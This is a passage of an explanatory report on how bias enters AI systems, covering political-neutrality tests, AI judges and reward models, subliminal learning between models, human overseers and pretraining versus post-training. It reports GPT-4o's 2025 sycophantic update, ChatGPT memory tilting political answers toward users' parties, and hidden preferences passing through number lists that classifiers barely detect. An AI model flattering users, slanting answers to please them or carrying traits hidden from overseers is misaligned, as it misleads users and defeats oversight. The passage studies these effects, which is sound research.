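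A balanced answer lowered each side's approval by less than 10 per cent on average, compared with an answer that argued only for that side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval dropped by 26 per cent. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

That participant's objection has serious defenders. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on the history of neutral media, notes that the former US Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views, drew criticism for giving fringe views equal time. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is "only one of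 the values that we actually care about". She worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

Stray replies that equal treatment rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold the opinions, and does not imply that the opinions are equally good. The 2026 study also avoided purely factual disputes. It asked whether people favour carbon taxes, for example, not whether the climate is changing.

Stray calls deciding who counts as a side perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal, because nobody can survey every group and an adversary could try to make a fringe position look popular. Somebody has to list the sides before the survey starts, so the rule writers still choose whom to ask, even though the definition stops them from choosing the answer.

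### Companies that test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Each company wrote the grading criteria and had an AI judge apply them to the answers, and neither test relied on the approval of opposing groups.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than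 strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about subjects such as recipes and code. If only one answer in 100 concerned politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers.

The results were much less favourable in the Post's June 2026 test, in which OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers, even though the test's 30-word limit left little room for balance.

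*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticizes OpenAI's test for focusing more on whether the model validates the user than on whether its answers are true. The article also points out that OpenAI did not say who wrote the questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of AI models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and one for an essay defending its Republican counterpart. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both requests in each pair received equally helpful and detailed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so the comparison was not quite equal.

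Grok's high score is consistent with the election study, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still name a Republican when a user insists that it pick one candidate.

Stray and colleagues object that companies' tests are proprietary, leave out human evaluation and reduce every issue to liberal against conservative. The first complaint is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions. Anthropic also checked its judge against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs. People who graded pairs in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. The agreement between models shows that they apply the criteria similarly, but it does not show that people on both sides would accept those criteria.

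Anthropic also uses some of its written rules directly in training. It has rewarded Claude for answers that fit certain statements, including one about answering so that people could identify it as neither "a conservative nor liberal". This is probably the most direct case of rule writers choosing how a model handles politics, since a company employee writes the statement that training rewards the model for matching. Anthropic calls the process experimental and keeps revising the statements.

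### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has also set neutrality rules for the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires these models to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

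In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to carry out the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must give users a way to report biased answers and supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. An agency may also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

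Some Democrats feared that the order would tilt AI to the right, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said that its main target was diversity, equity and inclusion. Vought's guidance is milder. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that it reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the order's name. The guidance also sets no minimum score for models and names no test, so an agency may have to rely mostly on the company's own definition of neutral and its own measurements.

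Agencies are still putting the guidance into effect. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave the department's contracting officers their instructions on 8 May. The guidance runs until December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The chatbots' politics seem to have changed little. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* concluded from the Post's results that the administration's campaign had made no difference so far.

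## The view that AI supervisors now pass on bias

Developers increasingly use one model to apply the written rules to another model's answers. On this view, a model that rates answers or writes examples has biases from its own training, and the new model learns them along with the rules. The people who wrote the rules did not choose these biases and may not know about them.

Anthropic popularised the practice with *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People supplied a short list of principles, and a model judged answers by them. Anthropic expected people to need AI help to supervise systems as capable as themselves. It also wanted an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them, principles that outsiders could read, and a way to change its aims without collecting new human labels.

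When a task has no single right answer, developers can have an AI judge grade each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use the grade as the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) describes using this method to train a model to follow complicated instructions. Experts had written about seven criteria per request, and the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average grade rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. A check with a different judge also showed improvement but was inconclusive, so part of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the first judge's preferences.

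AI models also help train the models that act as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score the same answers, and a smaller grading model learns to match their median score. Using the median removes an isolated mistake by one model but keeps any bias that most of them share.

Developers also use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, distillation has largely replaced human-written answers for teaching models to follow instructions. Lambert adds in *Lecture 7* that synthetic data worked in post-training only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. AI ratings cost a fraction of what human ratings do, and some people hired as raters secretly use AI anyway.

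Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If so, replacing human raters with AI judges is risky, because random errors harm RLHF much less than shared ones. Suppose many raters compare plain answers with equally good flowery ones. People's tastes vary, so they might choose the flowery answer 55 per cent of the time. A single AI judge with a slight preference for flowery prose could choose it nearly every time, and the reward model would then learn a much larger gap in reward between the two styles.

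### What reward models inherit

A reward model is an AI supervisor even when people supply every rating. Developers usually start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and retrain it to give scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether values learned from that text survive the retraining.

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, so the researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. They take a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token as the answer. Sorting the scores shows the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without any sampling. In earlier work with this method, Christian and others compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the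 same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used word lists that psychologists had validated, covering agency (words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends").

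When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher as answers than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the Llama models were not simply giving agency words high scores whatever the question. The difference was about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

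In a search of the models' whole shared vocabulary, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families favored communion, but the Llama models did so less strongly, which is a difference in slant on a contested question.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the slant in the language models underneath. They found the same split in how likely small Gemma and Llama models were to answer with each of 82 nouns. It was present in the pretrained versions, before any post-training. They also compared the two models' probabilities for every token they had in common. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it q, its score is

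½(p + q)·(log q − log p).

The first factor gives little weight to tokens that neither model would use. The second is positive when Llama is more likely than the other model to use the token. As a check, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked all ten at the top.

Out of roughly 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, with only a formatting mark below it. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The gap generally grew with model size.

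More human ratings reduced the difference. The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank at first, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. They also trained with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of the difference. The source of the ratings mattered little.

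Even that much data was not always enough. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and it still differed from Llama's at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a technique that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

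The training experiments used models with only two or three billion parameters, and the main tests used single words. The study also measured scores without training a chatbot on them, so the effect on users is unknown. It does show that two developers can use the same ratings and end up with different values in their reward models, a problem that hiring different raters would not address.

### What sways an AI judge

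An AI judge typically reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Researchers test it by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did this with seven language models, using tests from a 2025 benchmark called CALM. A judge may also change its verdict when it sees an identical prompt again, so they subtracted those changes:

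excess = share of verdicts that change after the alteration − share that change on repetition.

Position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or second, used to be the best-known fault of AI judges. Swapping the answers changed 37 more verdicts in 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. For the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it changed at most 6 more.

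Length bias has changed direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges penalise padding. This helps when the worse answer is padded, but when the better answer was padded, all five judges penalised it too often, despite instructions to ignore length. Emotional wording and citations swayed the newer judges as much as the older ones. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the emotional versions, written by GPT-4-Turbo, may have been less clear, and the citations were invented.

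Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. All eight had a position bias. Two are built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two changed 26 and 27 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Turning a language model into a cheaper judge can therefore make a slight bias much stronger.

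Position bias is a bigger problem for developers who still use older open models as judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four families of such models. When the order of the answers changed, 55.4 per cent of the pairs got a different winner, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges comparing answers about images were more vulnerable to length than to position.

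*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. It is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues studied a related bias, a preference for answers from the judge's own family of models, and found a way round this difficulty. They kept the answers the same and changed the judge. For each family,

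lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other families' judges.

Qwen's answers received 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The gap between the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers and its support for other families' answers is larger, at 16 points, but much of it reflects the quality of Qwen's answers. The first comparison corrects for this, and by that measure the judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

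Familiarity explains a good part of this preference. Each token was about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own model family as in answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 per cent, though this does not prove that familiarity caused the preference. Zhang and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar wording in human raters. But the style familiar to an AI judge is its own family's, so a judge that trains a related model may reinforce habits the two already share.

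A mixed panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model family. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's composition changed 18.5 per cent of outcomes relative to those of a balanced panel. But a mixed panel cannot remove errors that its judges share, and they seem to share many. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same altered prompts tended to change the verdicts of both language models and decision models, with a correlation of 0.95.

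### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026, calling it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the animal, they trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary model did.

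The effect appears when teacher and student start from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. One proposed explanation is that the preference shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with the same internal structure can best reproduce those numbers by shifting in the same direction, and so acquires the preference as a side effect. In a model with a different structure, the same numbers would not produce that shift. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing the teacher's direction from the training data prevented the transfer, and data produced by adding the direction made students name cats about 20 times as often as the original model.

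van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result independently and extended it to people. Politicians transferred more strongly than animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers after training on number lists from a teacher told to love him, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on ordinary lists. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed this kind of transfer. In a check on one of the animals, a classifier trained to tell the teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

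The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Lists of chess moves transferred preferences less well than numbers did. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested ordinary paraphrased text and found strong transfer for two of five traits.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The capacity of this addition is called its rank. Transfer was weak when the rank was too low or too high, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

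The transfer also required similar instructions in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when both used Qwen's usual system prompt, but in 13 per cent when the researchers removed the prompt for testing. The unmodified model named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers.

Researchers disagree about whether to call the effect an artifact. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another team that also found the effect only with low-rank training but considers this part of the mechanism. In the paper's own experiments, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as each student taught the next. LoRA is widely used, so an effect limited to it could still matter. The original experiments mainly used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

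An AI judge may be able to pass on a preference without writing anything that the student model sees. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small student models write nonsense syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, and its scores were the only feedback. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourite animals, the transfer stopped.

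These effects were small. In a typical successful case, the odds of the student naming one animal over another shifted by about 7 per cent, and at most two versions changed which animal the student named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, and developers often choose such judges. Judges that favoured rude or harsh answers influenced how Qwen students described themselves, but by no more than about one percentage point. In some settings the students moved away from the judge's preference.

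Most of these experiments gave a model an artificially strong preference. An ordinary teacher model's milder preferences may transfer less, and a developer can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher or judge from an unrelated model family. A company that uses its own models to train their successors would then have to rely on a competitor's model.

### The case for AI supervisors

Defenders of AI supervisors can point out that human raters also favour length, familiar wording and agreement, and are much harder to test. AI judges are also more consistent. In Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, they agreed with one another more often than human graders did. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts on a set of everyday requests.

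AI judges that are each consistent can still interpret the same rule differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex and never did what the user asked. Claude, with essentially the same instructions, marked such pairs down. The choice of judge therefore partly determined what counted as even-handed.

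AI graders have a clearer advantage in speed and cost. RAND, the American research organisation, found that its best AI grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, with several orders of magnitude less time and money. But the AI graders' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points.

AI judges are also cheap enough to audit thoroughly. Lukassen and colleagues sent each judge 15,195 prompts, most of them altered in some way. At the prices they report, sending that many prompts would cost about $5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $111 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute has developed a statistical method that estimates how much an answer's length, or the model that wrote it, influences AI and human graders.

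Some faults that audits find are easy to correct. A developer can run a decision model on each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, which cancels position bias exactly and only doubles a very small cost. This method would not work well with a person, who would remember the first verdict.

Audits can also look for unfair treatment of groups. Lukassen and colleagues added notes identifying an answer's author as, for example, a refugee, a Muslim or a woman. For the typical decision model, these notes changed 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while a note identifying the author as a software engineer changed 4, so the named groups had no detectable effect of their own. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of fairness. Real text reveals identity through names, dialect and subject matter, which their test did not vary.

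## The view that bias arises among overseers and users

Developers usually test an AI system on its own, but an employer, a judge or a voter then decides what to do with its output. On this view, a system can pass its tests and still produce biased results because of the people who check and use it. Suppose a hiring program recommends half of the men who apply and half of the women. If a manager interviews every recommended man but only three in four of the recommended women, 50 per cent of male applicants and 37.5 per cent of female applicants will get an interview. The women's rate is 0.75 times the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies use, yet a test of the program alone would show equal recommendation rates.

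Friedman and Nissenbaum's "emergent bias" also appears only when a system is in use, but the users in their examples had no influence on the machine. Chatbot users have some influence, because their reactions can become training signals. They may also pick up a system's errors and repeat them in other work, including training or checking later systems.

### Overseers who follow biased advice

Most employers that use AI to screen applicants keep a person in the process, and European law requires human oversight of some AI systems partly to prevent discrimination. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people in this role correct racial bias in the AI's advice.

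Researchers gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from another racial group, whose names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose either mostly white candidates or mostly candidates from the other group. Participants did this once without AI and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés.

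The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI's advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
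| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference of their own here, but they reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and followed its severe bias about 90 per cent of the time. Doubting the AI did little to reduce its influence. Among people who called its recommendations poor, severe bias in favour of the other group still cut the chance of making a mostly white selection by 45 percentage points.

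The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. A hint from any source might break a tie, and the experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else. Each participant also saw only one set of severely biased recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. But a manager who fills one vacancy at a time can't see a pattern either. Collier discovered the bias at St George's by running the same form twice with different details, which reviewers of individual cases rarely do.

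### Overseers who overrule advice to suit themselves

Professionals were much less obedient in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each decided 12 times which of two applicants should get a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

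A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the AI's score for each characteristic, so participants with the generic AI could see that it scored women lower.

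Even when one applicant had a much better overall grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Yet even this weak influence changed which gender they treated unfairly. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

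The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to say they preferred people of their own nationality, and these stated preferences affected their choices as much with either AI as without one. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that a prejudiced person might use fair advice as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

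*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes Stevenson and Doleac's study of real sentencing decisions, in which race helped to predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. Black offenders received longer sentences, which suggests that some of these departures added bias. But the review also cites work in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm, so a rule against overruling it would also prevent some better decisions.

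### Users' approval as a training signal

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 an update to the model GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

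The update had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a plain one, while users' clicks score it 0.4 higher. If clicks have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer's total is

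0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08,

so training discourages flattery. If their weight rises to 0.4, the total becomes

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.04,

and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights, but they show how a model could become more sycophantic although neither signal had changed.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The company had also released it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

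The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it counted the same kind of clicks that had helped to train the model. If people prefer flattering answers, a model that flatters them will do well in a test of their preferences. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises evidence that they do, from a study by Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. In that study, sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but raised their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

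OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. It still considers the clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After the withdrawal, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over such behaviour, even when users' responses look good.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

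A chatbot can also adapt to one user without any retraining. ChatGPT's memory draws on a person's earlier conversations. Researchers who test the model through the developer interface don't have those conversations, so a Princeton University team tested it in people's own accounts just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that put the same kinds of political questions to ChatGPT. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

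Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3, for the Democratic side, to +3, for the Republican side, without knowing which answers had used memory. ChatGPT never answers a question in exactly the same way twice, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with memory on and off − average gap between two answers with the same setting.

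The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. In the starkest example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

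The average shift is small, and the researchers say their findings are preliminary and the numbers may change. Their use of AI judges is a limited weakness, because a judge that always leans slightly left will do so for all four answers to a question, and the lean cancels out when the researchers compare them. It would not cancel out if the judge reacted to personalisation itself, for instance by treating a mention of the user's own concerns as a sign of slant.

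Like sycophancy, this kind of slant could escape ordinary tests, because shifts towards opposite parties largely cancel out in an average over many users.

### People who keep a system's errors

Overseers can correct a biased system only if their own judgement stays independent of it. Vicente, Matute and colleagues tested this in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025), with 86 medical students and a fictitious disease. The students looked at images of tissue with cells in two colours and diagnosed each sample by the more common colour. Half of them also saw an AI's diagnosis. The AI was right for 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong for those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light.

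On that type, students with the AI erred 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for those without it. The researchers then removed the AI and gave everyone new samples. The students who had used it still got 26 per cent of that type wrong, compared with 1 per cent for the others. The error also spread to samples with equal numbers of each colour, which the AI had never diagnosed. Students who had used the AI gave 76 per cent of these samples the diagnosis it would wrongly have given the 40/60 type, compared with 39 per cent for the others.

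This is bias in the statistical sense, and the students could have avoided it by applying the rule they had learned at the start. Those who made the most errors also tended to rate the AI as more helpful. The AI made students slightly more accurate on the other samples, and that benefit lasted too. Vicente and colleagues tested the students straight after the AI-assisted task, so the experiment does not show whether the errors would have lasted a week, or whether teachers and follow-up results would have corrected them in real diagnosis.

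In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot traced a bias from people to a machine and back to other people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

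The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a three-point bias, it reproduced the bias exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it labelled every set sad. The same kind of majority guessing led the picture classifiers to label too many of the people cooking as women.

A new group of people then judged each set before seeing the network's answer. They began with almost no bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time, but by the last round they chose it 61 per cent of the time. People who saw other people's answers showed no such change. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, their rate of choosing "more sad" reached only 55 per cent.

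The same study found a similar effect on a stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed a white man in 85 per cent of its pictures of financial managers. After people looked briefly at these pictures, the share who picked a white man from six faces as the most likely financial manager rose from 32 to 38 per cent. The share did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

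Someone who has picked up a system's errors may later label data or check another system. A student who trained with a faulty diagnostic tool could go on to grade the X-rays used to train its successor, and the new developers would have no reason to suspect those grades. No participant in either study went on to train a second system, so this step is an inference. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect on people lasts. Their results imply that the loop can also reduce errors, because people who worked with an accurate algorithm made better judgements of their own.

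### When human review catches errors

Defenders of human review can point to a Danish study of real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI listed 100 candidates. Recruiters could check the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. The researchers measured gender balance as

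the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted ÷ the share of men whom they contacted,

so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Contacting the AI's top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who skipped the list reached 0.81, and those who checked it and then searched for themselves reached 0.85.

Recruiters chose which lists to check, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kind of vacancy. There is stronger evidence that recruiters improved on the AI's balance, because the improvement also appears when the vacancies are the same. Where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people they contacted had a ratio of 0.85. The balance improved at each step, from the candidates recruiters saw, to those whose details they opened, to those they contacted. But the measure compares women and men across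 the whole database, and cannot show whether recruiters chose the best person for any one job.

These recruiters had several advantages over the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could not easily favour men. Recruiters could also look beyond the AI's list, and the candidates they found this way were the most balanced group, with a ratio of 0.88. The American participants saw strong signals of race, had four minutes, and could choose from only five people.

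Telling overseers about a bias has had mixed results. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made fairer parole decisions when a visual explanation showed them the AI's bias as they decided. The European professionals could also see that their generic AI marked women down, but it still influenced them. This may be partly because they had little financial reason to correct the bias, since most of them would have earned more by following either AI completely. In interviews, some also put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair.

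Overseers must also notice which recommendations are wrong. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Feedback might help overseers learn, but they often don't get it. The medical students never found out which diagnoses they had got wrong, and the European professionals complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. Jobindex does not know which of the candidates its recruiters contact are eventually hired.

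## Does bias enter in pretraining or in post-training?

How a developer should correct a model's bias depends partly on when the model acquired it. If a stereotype is firmly in place by the end of pretraining, better trainers may teach the model not to voice it but probably won't remove it. Cleaning up the pretraining text won't prevent a political slant that comes from example answers or ratings. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about when bias enters, largely because they have tested for different kinds of bias in different ways.

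Researchers studying this need both the base model and the post-trained model, and ideally checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during training. Few companies release all of these, so most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models.

### National slant in seven pairs of models

The main evidence that bias enters in post-training concerns national slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and finished versions of models from seven labs. They wrote 79 short accounts, each describing a conflict between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace. The aircraft's country blames a navigation error, while the country that shot it down says the intrusion was deliberate.

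The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, because a real preference for one country should reverse the answer. Their primary analyses used the 31 scenarios in which the answers usually did reverse. For each pair that included China, they calculated

log P(model picks China) − log P(model picks the other country),

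and averaged over both orders of the names. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows the scores of the four Chinese models when the prompts were in English.

| Model and maker | Base | Finished | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4, Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
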